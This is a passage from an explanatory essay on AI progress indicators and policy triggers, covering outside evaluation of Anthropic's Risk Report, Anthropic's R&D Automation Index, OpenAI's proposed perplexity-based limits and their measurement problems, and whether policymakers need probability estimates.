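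Sarma and colleagues advise against responding automatically to AI milestones. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would use triggers to prompt a reassessment, since people can't know in advance what a given result will mean. This approach is sensible for a government that faces many kinds of AI, but it gives a company under commercial pressure a lot of room to postpone a costly step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to its policy. The update may have been justified, but a company that can rewrite its own rule is only loosely bound by it.

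### Outside evaluators and company figures

Outsiders have begun to see more of the evidence that AI companies hold, though on terms that the companies set.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of another part of the August report, drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any of it, but made no redactions. METR had much wider access for its November assessment, but redactions keep the public from checking most of the evidence. Zvi suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which is about 100 pages long, and endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

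Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company on a continuing basis, which it treats as separate from METR's project. According to Zvi, OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of this too. These evaluators could shorten the delay between a new model and an independent judgement of it. They would add most to the public record if they could publish a few agreed figures on a fixed schedule without needing the company's approval.

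Companies also publish their own indicators. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's research from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works fully autonomously). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but no measured area had reached full autonomy.

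An index like this directly measures a cause of progress, so it could supply a causal model with a missing input. It could also serve as a trigger, but someone would have to define the terms first. Whether Anthropic has passed Sarma and colleagues' mark of 50% depends on how much of the work between collaboration and AL4 counts as "substantially automated". Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems grade work done by AI is risky. OpenAI's published success rates for its research agents have similar limits, since OpenAI chooses the tasks and measures the results.

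Sarma and colleagues think only the companies can track this well, because outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs. They suggest that companies agree on common measurements, perhaps with the government's help, because a company that publishes alone may help its competitors or attract regulators.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

In late 2026, OpenAI released a measurement that doesn't depend on tasks at all. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well its base models predict text. A base model is a language model after its first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then test it on text that they kept out of the training data. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *n* tokens that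 actually came next, its score is

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to this score, if the logarithms are natural. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to let their models' prediction scores fall below certain levels until they have better ways to understand and monitor the models. Lower scores mean better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model, which began to solve open problems in mathematics, scored about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities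 at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He hasn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

The measure has some advantages for a forecaster. Developers don't need to pay people to attempt month-long tasks, and the score doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does. A limit based on it would also cover dangers nobody has thought to test for.

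But the series would have missed the most important change in the record. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. Over the same period, METR's time horizons rose about a hundredfold, from under four minutes to about six hours. The gains came from reasoning and other training after the base model, which perplexity doesn't measure. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have prevented any of that progress.

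Scores fell steeply again in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. METR thought that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. These accounts don't contradict each other, because they concern different companies and measures, but they are a reason not to assume that METR's finding holds everywhere.

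Comparing companies by perplexity is also difficult. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, so that the logarithms for the whole file add up to −80 for both. If one divides the file into 100 tokens and the other into 80, they score 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

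GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Zvi reports a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this, but outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI controls the test text and the models. Even if every score is right, the series adds hardly any new observations, because it covers much the same models as the other records.

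### Do policymakers need probabilities at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can normally base a probability on the frequency of similar past events or on a well-tested theory. She has neither for extinction by AI, so her number is a personal judgement. Nobody can check whether she is good at such judgements, because the events are too rare to build a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a number it can't justify to those who disagree. They prefer policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates.

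Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have some of the same weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed forecasts.

The usual reply is that every choice implies probabilities, so nobody can decide without them. A government that rejects the precaution costing 6 is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 2%. That estimate needs justifying just as a higher one would, and leaving it unstated only makes it harder to criticise.

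Robust decision making also depends on probabilities. Suppose the government in the earlier example thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger comes in 2030. The two-stage plan then costs less on average than building everything now only if the chance of danger in 2027 is below 38%. Anyone who chooses that plan to keep expected costs low is assuming that the chance is below 38%, even if she hasn't calculated the limit.

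The reply is correct, but the government needs much less than a forecast. It only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 38%, and people who would never agree on a number may still agree on that. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when the threshold falls inside the disputed range, such as a threshold of one-third when estimates run from 5% to 60%. A government that acts in that case is choosing one contested model over another and should admit it.

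Better forecasting questions would also help. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate how policies would affect the outcome, such as how much a given investment or agreement would delay a dangerous capability.
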